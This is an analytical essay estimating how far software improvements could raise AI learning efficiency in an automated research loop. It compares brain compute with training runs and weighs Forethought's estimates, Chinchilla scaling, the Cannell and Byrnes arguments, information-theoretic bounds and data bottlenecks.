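An AI system produced the model with the highest overall score in September. Yang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, say their Qiushi Engine carried out the whole research programme by itself, from reading the literature to designing and running the experiments. Its first model scored 42.02 and its second 42.25, while the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. This is the team's own account, but the system was working on the problem that a software-only loop would have to solve, and so far it has raised the score by only a fraction of a point.

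BabyLM's models get about as many words as a child but far less computation, so their results don't show that a machine needs more data than a human. One of the organisers' own Strict models has about 120 million parameters and trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token for the forward and backward passes, so the run used about 1e18 FLOP. By age ten a brain has used about 3e23, some 300,000 times as much. No one has tried to train an expert on 100 million words with 1e24 FLOP, about as much computation per word as a brain uses, and it isn't obvious how one would. In the 2025 Strict and Strict-Small tracks, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the computation a team used and its score. The teams had not found a way to use extra computation per word to raise their scores, and the way brains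 use theirs is presumably a large part of why they learn efficiently.

### What evolution had already done

A common objection to this comparison is that it leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. On this view, the 1e24 FLOP of a lifetime corresponds to the light further training that a finished model gets, and evolution did the most computationally demanding part beforehand. An AI that starts from random numbers needs the computation for both.

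The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could have passed on to the brain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold about 6e9 bits. Forethought gives an upper limit of about 1e9 bits on what the genome could contribute to the brain's learning algorithm. This is below the raw capacity, but reasonable if much of our DNA has nothing to do with the brain. An adult has at least 1e14 synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, that is more than 10,000 times what the genome can hold, so most of what an adult brain stores must come from experience or chance.

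A billion bits is about enough to store the 120 million parameters of that BabyLM model at 8 bits each, so evolution cannot have passed on anything like the trained parameters of a large language model. A billion bits can hold instructions for which kinds of cell to grow, roughly how to wire them, how synapses should change with use, and what a baby should find interesting. In some animals these instructions include skills, such as a foal's ability to stand within hours of birth. But writing is only about 5,000 years old and programming less than a century old, which is far too recent for selection to have shaped a brain for them. Every expert therefore had to learn the abilities that matter most for automating AI research.

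A short recipe can still take a huge amount of computation to find. A random 40-digit number holds only about 133 bits, yet someone who had to guess it could need up to 1e40 tries. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution together performed about 1e41 FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. Chips that could finish a 1e28 FLOP run in 100 days would need almost three trillion years to perform that much computation.

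But 1e41 FLOP is a poor estimate of the computation needed to find a good recipe. Most of that computation was animals living their lives, and selection favored those that had surviving offspring, whether or not they learned well. In several decades, and with a tiny fraction of 1e41 FLOP, AI researchers have found designs that learn language, mathematics and programming from random starting numbers. They can also aim directly at efficient learning and study brains for ideas.

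How much the objection matters depends on what one wants from the yardstick. The search for a good design is missing from the AI side too, since the 1e28 FLOP covers a single training run and none of the failed experiments that led to it. For locating the ceiling, leaving it out on both sides is right, because the ceiling concerns the best software anyone could ever have. If the 1e15 rate holds, 1e24 FLOP is enough for a learner that starts with the right billion bits or so, whatever it cost to find them. (A strict count would add those bits to what the learner has to be given, and how much they are worth in training is a separate question.)

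A prediction of what a software-only loop would achieve has to include the time and computation spent searching for better algorithms. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to find a recipe as good as the brain's through reasoning and whatever experiments those chips can run. The brain shows that such a recipe exists and is small, but it doesn't bound how long the search would take.

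## How much better than the brain a learner could be

The human brain uses about 1e24 FLOP to reach expertise, but nothing suggests that evolution found the most efficient way to learn. Brains had to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and learn within one lifetime. A learner without those limits might do much better. In Forethought's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways it could, guess how large each gain might be, and multiply the guesses.

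### Seven guesses and their product

| Gain over the brain | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data, since the brain gets too little for its size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Going beyond the variation between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
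| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between learners | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven | about 7,000 to 90 trillion | 4 to 14 |

Davidson and Houlden thought 14 orders of magnitude was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered their upper estimate of improvement beyond the brain to 10. They put the first system able to automate AI research 2 to 6 orders below the brain, so their total is 6 to 16 orders. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* splits the single figure of about 12 into 5 orders to reach the brain and 7 above it, "with very wide uncertainty".

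The paper's first version put the top of the product at 12 orders of magnitude. A reader found that the ranges added up to 14, and the authors corrected the sum but kept their cutoff at 10. The reader also doubted that 14 was too high, because nobody has a reference point for the limits of arbitrarily advanced technology and the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. One author replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had made. He suggested comparing energy use instead, where Landauer's limit leaves room for about six orders of magnitude of improvement over the brain. But that limit applies to hardware, not algorithms.

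Lowering the top of the range from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 matters less than it seems, because a total of 14 would require all seven gains to be at their maximum at once. If the gains were independent, and every value in each one's range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total would have a 90% chance of falling between about 6.5 and 11 orders, with its middle near 9. The middle of the paper's range of 4 to 10 is 7, so its allowance for double counting lowers the central estimate by about two orders, or a factor of 100.

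These estimates all rest on opinion. In a reply to a critic, Forethought said it got the ranges by asking various people how learning could improve on the brain and by how much, then having others review the answers. It added "better learning rules" to the list because a reviewer suggested it. In the same reply, Forethought accepted as fair the criticism that the true uncertainty is much wider than 6 to 16.

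### The undertrained brain

The largest of the seven gains comes from the Chinchilla rule for training language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more text. They found that the large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size, and that the best mix was about 20 tokens for each parameter. The rule is named after the model they built to test it.

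Davidson and Houlden treat each synapse as a parameter and each second of thirty years as a data point. This gives the brain 1e14 parameters and 1e9 data points. By the rule of 20 data points per parameter, a network that size should have 2e15 data points, and 1e9 data points are only enough for a network of 50 million parameters. The smaller network would take two million times less computation to train than the brain, but it would perform worse, because a smaller network learns less from the same data.

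Matching the brain therefore takes a somewhat larger network and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula from which one can work out how much more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the error in predicting the next token is

1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

The first term is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. With the brain's figures, the second term, the error from having too small a network, is 0.007, and the third, the error from having too little data, is 1.24. Almost all the avoidable error therefore comes from a lack of data. The network that reaches the same total error with the least training compute has about 250 million parameters and reads about 8 billion tokens.

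At six operations per parameter per token, training that network takes about 1.3e19 FLOP, while the brain, counted the same way, takes 6e23. The network therefore saves a factor of about 47,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden read a saving of more than 5 orders off a chart, and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the study of chip limits, calculated 4.5 with code. Davidson and Houlden say the brain uses more computation because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

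### Testing the rule on brains

A synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) counts only the cortex, at 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and gets 16 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as GPT-3. It also notes that only a small part of the brain deals with language. Using 16 trillion in the formula instead of 100 trillion reduces the saving from 4.7 to 3.9 orders of magnitude, so a miscount of synapses would weaken the argument but not refute it.

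The number of data points matters much more. If the brain takes in more than one per second, its shortage of data is less severe. The table keeps the brain's computation at 6e23 FLOP and changes only the number of data points per second.

| Data points per second | Data points in thirty years | Saving from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e9 | 4.7 orders of magnitude |
| 10 | 1e10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1e11 | 1.1 |
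| 1,000 | 1e12 | none |

Each tenfold increase in the assumed rate cuts the estimated gain by nearly two orders of magnitude. People can recognise images at ten per second, so that rate is at least as natural a choice as one per second. A thousand per second is near the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, but most of the input arriving at that rate repeats what came a moment earlier. Nobody knows which row describes a person, so the gain could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of tens of thousands.

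The formula may also not apply to brains. Taken literally, it implies that a network with 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens performs as well as a human expert. Developers have been training models of that size since 2019, and none of those models comes close. The formula describes one kind of network trained on text, and other kinds have different curves. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that a 2020 study of scaling found different curves even between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the older networks they replaced.

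Comparing human and chimpanzee brains gives another reason for doubt. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. In the formula, with 1e9 data points, tripling a network's parameters to 1e14 reduces its error by only about 0.1%. But the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and natural selection would hardly have sustained that energy use if the extra synapses did so little.

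The general idea behind the estimate is plausible even without the formula. Brains may use their enormous number of synapses to learn more from each experience, because animals have limited experience. An AI with plenty of data could then need far fewer connections. Someone who could study for a thousand years would surely learn more than anyone does in thirty. But the figure of 100,000 came from the formula, and without it the size of the gain is unknown.

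It also makes the gain harder to combine with the others. In the earlier example, the first machine could match the brain's efficiency by learning as much from each data point as a person does. To get the undertrained-brain gain as well, it would have to do this with about 400,000 times less computation per data point. If the brain learns so much from each experience because it does so much computation on each one, no learner could have both gains in full.

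Davidson and Houlden also include a downward reduction of 4.7 orders of magnitude in a sum that they read as an upward distance. By the same formula, a network of the ideal shape trained with 6e23 FLOP would reach an error that a brain-sized network could match only after about 400 human lifetimes of data. The upward gain is therefore 2.6 orders of magnitude, not 4.7.

Without this item, the other six gains multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude above the brain, and the total from the first automated researcher becomes 5 to 15 orders instead of 6 to 16. The top of the range falls by only one order because the authors had already cut four orders from it.

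### Overlaps among the other gains

The second gain comes from studying only relevant material. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning, so an AI that did this 24 hours a day would gain a factor of three, and more if the expert also spent years on poetry and history. But the 1e24 FLOP includes sleep, which seems to help the brain retain what it learned during the day, so some of the apparent waste is probably useful.

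For better data, Davidson and Houlden point out that people learn much faster when an outstanding teacher has organised the material. An AI could go further and provide demonstrations of superhuman performance. But some system would have to become superhuman first, and the computation that went into it counts too. Better teaching may also do little for the first five years, when children learn to see, move and talk. Those years take a sixth of the computation in a thirty-year education, so if nothing could shorten them, no improvement in later study could cut the total by more than a factor of six. (The cap would not apply to a learner that kept the same computation and used what it saved to learn more.)

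On the algorithm side, the gain from escaping the brain's physical constraints is hard to separate from the gain from correcting its apparent undertraining. One constraint is that signals travel slowly through a brain and each synapse changes only in response to what happens near it, whereas an AI's training method can adjust every parameter according to its effect on the final answer. Another is that a brain can't reuse the same connections in different places. An image network can apply one edge detector to every part of a picture, but a brain has to grow and train a separate detector for each part of its field of view. This requires many duplicate synapses, which are among those that made the brain look undertrained.

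Better learning rules are listed as a separate gain, but they overlap with freedom from physical constraints, which is already on the list. A learning rule that reaches every connection at once counts as both. The case for a separate gain is that evolution does not always find the best design. Davidson and Houlden's example is a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it began. An AI could also use learning rules far too complicated to fit in a genome, or have knowledge written directly into it, though someone would have to acquire that knowledge first.

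The estimate for variation between people starts from a rough calculation that doubling the computation in human learning adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then be equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or ten times the computation. Davidson and Houlden think such a gain might be possible by combining the best mutations that people already carry and making more changes of the same kind. However, IQ is a ranking within a population, with 15 points to one standard deviation, and 100 points above average is further out than anyone can measure. Mutations that improve a brain also presumably work by changing its wiring or its learning rules, which the list has already counted.

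Copies of an AI might share their internal activity directly instead of talking, which could make a large team much more capable. But this would not reduce the computation needed to train any one copy to a given ability, so coordination doesn't belong among the factors being multiplied.

The five gains other than coordination and the undertrained brain total about 2.5 to 8 orders of magnitude. The midpoints of their ranges add up to about 5, and overlaps between the gains would lower that. So on Forethought's own inputs, a learner 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as the brain is a more defensible central guess than the ten million in its note, though nobody has measured any of the five gains.

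### The case that the brain is already efficient

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and programmed graphics chips, thinks there is little room to improve on the brain. His *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, who had argued that the human brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as it could be. Yudkowsky reasoned that evolution had far longer to refine neurons than to refine general intelligence, and he thinks biology is especially inefficient at large, complicated things it began doing recently. He added that a neuron can perform only about 100 steps in sequence each second while a chip can perform a billion, so some thinking that takes a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little.

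Cannell's reply relies on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. New fields start far from the frontier and mature ones approach it. Programmers soon got the most out of each new generation of games hardware, and he thinks no one will ever run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600. He believes learning has matured in the same way. Neural circuits evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and distantly related animals ended up with similar designs. AI researchers then arrived at neural networks too. He concludes that an undiscovered design many orders of magnitude better is now unlikely.

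The Atari example works because we know what a game has to put on the screen and how little memory the machine has, but nobody can give a comparable description of what expert thinking requires. A commenter on Cannell's earlier post, *Brain efficiency*, said that agreement between brains and artificial networks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both could be far worse than some third kind of algorithm. Cannell disagreed.

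Another comment there gives a possible example of a third kind. A program that has to calculate a sine in two steps can only look it up in a giant table. With ten steps it can simplify the problem first and use a much smaller table, and with a few hundred it needs hardly any memory. If brains are too slow to take many steps in sequence, evolution may have been limited to the equivalent of the giant table. Cannell replied that moving data around a chip takes so much energy that highly parallel designs are still better. This matters for a software-only loop because it would have to run on graphics processors, which do thousands of things at once but are poor at long sequences of steps. An algorithm that needed fewer operations but had to do them one after another might not run any faster on them.

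Efficiency also depends on what one is trying to save. As another commenter put it, birds fly a long way on few calories, but aeroplanes are faster, and fuel is cheap. Natural selection strongly favoured saving energy and learning from few examples, since mistakes can be fatal. It put much less pressure on the number of operations, which is what training efficiency measures. So Cannell could be right that the brain is close to the limit of energy efficiency, and perhaps of data efficiency, but wrong about how much computation learning needs.

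Replies to Cannell's post included the objection that his argument proves too much. Everything he points to in human brains, such as a long evolutionary history and designs shared by many animals, is equally true of chimpanzee brains. Someone who reasoned as he does before humans existed would have concluded that no primate could become much more capable than the others. Cannell thinks human brains are ordinary primate brains scaled up, and that the great change was language, which let each person learn from earlier generations. Yudkowsky disagrees. According to the outline in *New report*, which introduced a 2013 paper of his, most of the difference between modern humans and Australopithecus, an ancestor with a brain about a third the size, was probably improved software. If so, evolution produced large software gains in about three million years, and it would be surprising if none remained.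 If Cannell is right, the human advantage came largely from better data, which is one of the sources of gains that Davidson and Houlden consider.

Even on Cannell's view, software has room to improve. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, so a first system trained with 1e28 FLOP would use 100 to 10,000 times more compute than necessary. He has also said that a lack of knowledge holds researchers back, and that if they knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a model of its size on about 1,000 graphics chips. A commenter who was less sure that the limit was near expected a 10- to 1,000-fold gain from software before progress needed new hardware.

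### The case for a far cheaper algorithm

Byrnes thinks human-level AI will need far less computation than today's models. He believes there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has found yet and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The genome that describes it is small, and little of it has changed since humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet with this design humans invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

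Byrnes guesses that this algorithm could reach human level on something like one gaming graphics card, including the training, with 1,000 times less computation than the language models of 2022 used. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6e23 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 6e20 FLOP, which a good gaming card of the time could perform in under three months. That is more than three orders of magnitude less than the brain's figure and more than seven less than a run of 1e28 FLOP. These are downward savings, the kind that Forethought expects to be smaller. Byrnes would therefore set the minimum computation much lower than Forethought does, and his estimate relies on a single discovery instead of a long series of improvements.

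One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that large, profitable advances rarely go unnoticed for years after they become possible. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the modern theory of cause and effect, which looks simple now but took decades to develop. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. Neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without success, so the search could take many more years. But researchers have only recently been able to afford training runs as large as a human lifetime of learning, so for most of that time they could not have tested a correct idea at full scale.

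His hardware estimate has a more specific weakness. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, after a few years of work on the AI's efficiency. He reasoned that a brain sends at most about 1e14 signals through its synapses each second, and that such a card can perform about 8e13 FLOP per second. A reply pointed out that the card reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, while most of the brain's connections are silent at any moment. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip would need about 1e16 FLOP per second to match the brain's signals. He also puts the brain's storage at about 10 terabytes, while a top graphics card has about 100 gigabytes.

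Byrnes would still be right if a much smaller network could do the same work, which is what Davidson and Houlden assume when they call the brain undertrained. The cortex can't settle that question, because it shows only that general learning is possible with about 1e24 FLOP and a very large number of synapses. Byrnes bases his claim that a thousandth of the computation would be enough on his own opinions about what the brain computes. As he notes, dozens of theories of the cortex disagree with one another, and none has yet produced a program that can do what the cortex does.

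## How much information training has to supply

Byrnes and Forethought both estimate the minimum computation a learner needs. A learner also needs a minimum amount of information. It cannot know more about the world than its data and starting design supply, whatever software it runs. Information theory offers a way to measure how much information it needs.

### Bits, entropy and the counting bound

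A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers are enough to find one item among about a million, because each answer halves the number left. A more predictable answer carries less information on average. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time supplies about 0.47 bits per toss, so a good code can record a thousand tosses in about 470 bits. Shannon called this average the entropy. It measures how uncertain someone is before seeing the result. An observation supplies information about a question by reducing uncertainty about its answer.

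A learner needs log<sub>2</sub> N bits of information to identify which of N equally likely hypotheses is right. If each example supplies at most b bits, the learner needs at least (log<sub>2</sub> N) / b examples. The sorting limit is a case of this bound, because the possible orders are the hypotheses and each comparison supplies at most one bit.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) assumes that an English speaker knows about 40,000 words and idioms. It gives the example of a child who already has the 40,000 meanings in mind and only has to learn which word goes with each. There are 40,000! possible pairings, so the child lacks 553,809 bits of information. An adult who points at a dog and says "dog" rules out 39,999 of the 40,000 possible meanings of that word, which supplies 15.29 bits. The child therefore needs at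 least 553,809 / 15.29, or about 36,000, lessons. The actual number is 39,999, because later lessons have fewer meanings to rule out and so supply less information.

The bound is less useful when the examples are noisy. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and a learner has to find out which. One toss supplies 0.53 bits towards the one bit needed, so the bound is two tosses. But 18% of the time, two tosses give one head and one tail, and the learner knows no more than at the start.

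A learner needs less information from data if its starting design already favours the right hypothesis. Forethought estimates that the human genome contributes up to 1e9 bits. A 3,000-line training program contains about a million bits, so an AI that starts from random weights has to get nearly all its information from data.

### What English text can teach

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how much information English carries by having people guess a text one letter at a time. They guessed each letter until they got it right, and he recorded the number of tries. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. The list of tries holds as much information as the passage, since someone who would make the same guesses could rebuild the text from it. But the list is mostly ones, so it takes few bits to record. From such lists, Shannon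 calculated that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who has seen the previous 100. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the figure would be about 4.75 bits.

In 1978 Cover and King refined Shannon's game by having people bet on the next letter, and got an upper bound of 1.25 bits, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). Language models give such estimates directly, because they assign a probability to every possible next token. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the estimates from four models fell within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. The models' uncertainty about ordinary web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters, and seemed to level off only for poetry.

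*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) went further, using old books and scientific papers of up to about 131,000 tokens. Each doubling of the context still made the next words easier to predict, though each gain was only about four fifths of the previous one. The entropy of English is therefore still unknown, and every measurement made with a model is only an upper bound. One bit per character is a generous round figure. Scheibner and colleagues counted 4.79 characters per token in web text, so one bit per character is about 5 bits per token.

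Most of those 5 bits are no use to a learner. Some of them are accidents, such as the name a novelist picks for a character, and don't help predict any other text. A learner can gain from a token only the gap between its own prediction and the best possible one. For a very large network, the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues puts this gap after ten trillion tokens at 410.7 / (10<sup>13</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> = 0.094 in natural-log units, or 0.14 bits. The gap was wider earlier in the run and averages about 0.19 bits per token, so the network learns at most about 2 trillion bits from all ten trillion tokens. This estimate depends on the formula's fitted value for the best possible prediction. If better prediction is possible, the network could learn more from each token.

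### What a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store. They generated biographies of invented people, choosing each birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so that the facts followed no pattern and contained a known number of bits. Then they trained models on the biographies and tested what the models had learned. With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or design, although an 8-bit parameter could hold up to 8. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

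Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training for the models to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, they stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a marker in front of every useful passage raised this to one half.

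Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different test and found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns and can only be memorised. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. Models trained on real text memorised passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace specific memories with general patterns. Capacity also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a small network that had to memorise random labels.

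These figures roughly match the estimate of what text can teach. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best network for ten trillion tokens has 500 billion parameters. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 1 to 1.8 trillion bits, close to the 2 trillion the text can teach. The agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that large models store more than a tiny share of what they could learn from their text. Small models clearly store only a tiny share. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that could hold less than a two-thousandth of the information in its text.

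### What a person remembers

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult remembers about 1e9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. In the experiments Landauer analysed, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes to days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which even a vague memory can help answer. To allow for good guesses, Landauer often compared the test-takers' scores with those of people who had never seen the material. People remembered about two bits for each second they had spent on the material, whatever kind it was. At that rate, a lifetime adds up to somewhat over 1e9 bits.

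Merkle thinks Landauer's estimate is good only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer (1988) answered a published critique in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, insisting on the distinction in the title. A brain with 1e14 synapses has about 100,000 for every bit Landauer thinks it remembers.

Other researchers' estimates are similarly small. Mollica and Piantadosi put everything an adult knows about English at 12.5 million bits, about 1% of Landauer's total. About 12 million of these are the meanings of words, and fewer than 1,000 are grammar. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that a person's behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. At that rate, recording everything someone did in thirty years would take about 1e10 bits. Sauerbrei and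 Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view carries most of the information a person handles. The objection matters more for robots than for AI researchers.

### The smallest expert the bound allows

Suppose an expert needs to know 1e9 bits. The table compares the smallest model that could hold that much information, and the least training data that could supply it, with the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention. The computation assumes six operations per parameter per token.

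| | Least for 1e9 bits | Present small model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, at 2 bits each | 500 million | 8 billion | 16 |
| Tokens, if all 5 bits in each are useful | 200 million | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Tokens, at 0.19 bits each | about 5 billion | 15 trillion | about 3,000 |
| Training FLOP with 200 million tokens | 6e17 | 7e23 | about 1 million |

Counting the information that training has to supply therefore barely lowers the limit on how far software can improve AI. A single chip that performs 1e15 FLOP per second would finish the smallest training run that could supply this information in ten minutes. Including the genome's 1e9 bits only doubles the number of parameters and tokens, so the run would take four times as long.

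Nobody should expect to train such an expert, or the one with 250 million parameters implied by the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. One reason is that if each fact has to appear 1,000 times, 200 million tokens become 200 billion. Another is that Landauer counted only what people could recall or recognise, which leaves out much of what makes an expert good at research. He also speculated that people can use their memories flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs for storage. A network filled to its limit with facts might recite them and do little else. The results from Morris and colleagues point somewhat the other way, since their models began to learn general patterns only once they had run out of room to memorise.

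Learning theory also shows how many examples would be enough. Suppose one of N hypotheses is exactly right, the examples are random yes-or-no cases without errors, and the learner can check every hypothesis and keep one that fits them all. Then (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples are enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. A hypothesis with a higher error rate is very unlikely to fit that many examples by luck. If identifying the right hypothesis takes a billion bits, and ε and δ are both 1%, about 70 billion examples are enough, while the counting bound is one billion.

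So a learner with unlimited computing power would need only a modest amount of data. But it would have to check 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> hypotheses, which no computer could ever do. As in many learning problems, the limit is computation rather than data.

### What a loop can learn without new data

A software-only loop could do a great deal of thinking about the data it already has. The data processing inequality limits what that thinking can add. Call some fact about the world W, the data D, and whatever the learner makes from the data Z. If I(W; D) is the number of bits by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about W, then

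I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D)

The proof relies on the fact that anyone who has D could make Z themselves, so Z adds no information about W beyond what D contains. In the two-coin example, one toss supplies 0.53 bits about which coin it is. If a language model wrote a million essays about that toss, someone who read them all would still have at most 0.53 bits.

The theorem measures information without accounting for the computation needed to extract it. The product of two large primes completely determines them, so in Shannon's sense there is no uncertainty about the primes once the product is known. Yet if each prime has 300 digits, nobody knows a practical way to find them on existing computers. Processing can't add information about the world, but it can put information a learner already has into a form the learner can use.

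Chess is the clearest case. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows them has all the information about the game. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules and mastered chess after four hours of training against itself, without any human games, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. It needed a great many chips, because finding good moves takes an enormous amount of computation.

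Biology is different because nobody has a complete set of rules that a computer could work through. Whether a new compound damages the liver depends on details of the body that no one has written down, so someone has to test it. Markets are harder still, because a price depends on what other people are about to do, and a trading rule learned from old prices can stop working once enough traders follow it.

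Better thinking would still help by leading to better experiments. Suppose exactly one compound in a million works and a test gives a yes or a no. If the researcher could mix half of the remaining compounds into each test, 20 tests would find it. Testing them one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average, because the answer is almost always no and an early test provides only about 0.00002 bits of information on average. A very capable AI might get much closer to 20, but even a perfect one could not guarantee success with fewer.

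AI research has something in common with both. The result of a training run follows from the code, the data and the random starting numbers, all of which the company has. In principle, the loop could find better software without any outside information, as AlphaZero learned chess. In practice, nobody can work out how well a new method will do without training something with it, so the loop has to use computation to get that information. A comparison that shows only which of two methods did better supplies at most one bit of information, whether each run takes 1e20 FLOP or 1e26.

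The loop also needs a way to tell which model is better. A company can test a model's programming on its own computers, but to find out whether the model gives good medical advice, the company eventually needs patients, or doctors who have seen them.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that AI systems produce, and it works best where a program can check the results. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes how an AI can write many maths problems, keep only those whose solutions pass the check, and train the next model on them. This is a form of self-play. The rules of mathematics determine which proofs are valid, so the models can keep improving at proofs for as long as they have the computation.

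Without a check, a model that trains on its own writing can learn only what it already knew, including its mistakes. Rewriting existing text can still help. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models must see a fact many times to store it, and in one of their experiments a language model wrote each biography 40 times, so 25 training passes gave 1,000 exposures. An AI could do the same for facts that are rare on the internet. It could also remove junk or label reliable sources, which in their experiments made a large difference to what the model stored. None of this adds information about the world, but it lets a model of the same size learn more of what the text contains.

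A fast simulated practice environment lets a model try actions and earn rewards far more often than a person could, but it contains only what its builders knew or could work out. A model that practises in a simulated laboratory learns how the simulation behaves, including anything the builders got wrong about real cells.

### The argument that data will slow the loop

Some people expect a shortage of data to slow the loop more than a shortage of computation will. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that even the skills of AI research take real-world experience to learn, such as judging which ideas are worth trying, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed thinks that if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a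 camera and explained their work aloud, it would still take months to collect enough recordings to begin, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and many such delays would stretch the process by several years.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for leading AI companies, and he says experts are currently in short supply. For example, building an environment that teaches models to resist malicious instructions takes people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few of them. If companies try to go too fast, he said, "you'll just produce slop." The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of recorded examples of experts at work in every field.

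Davidson answers that a more efficient way of learning must exist, because people need much less data. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He expects AI researchers to find such a method quickly, train it mostly on digital tasks and use a small amount of human data to check that it works elsewhere. He adds that AI companies will spend even more on data if a lack of it holds them back.

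The driving example supports both sides. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a teenager would retain only about 144,000 bits from 20 hours of lessons, although his experiments did not cover physical skills. A new skill can therefore take very little data. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, and has probably sat in a car for hundreds of hours. A model that has read trillions of tokens has also had a long preparation. If it still needs far more examples than the teenager, the weakness is in its software, which the loop would be trying to improve.

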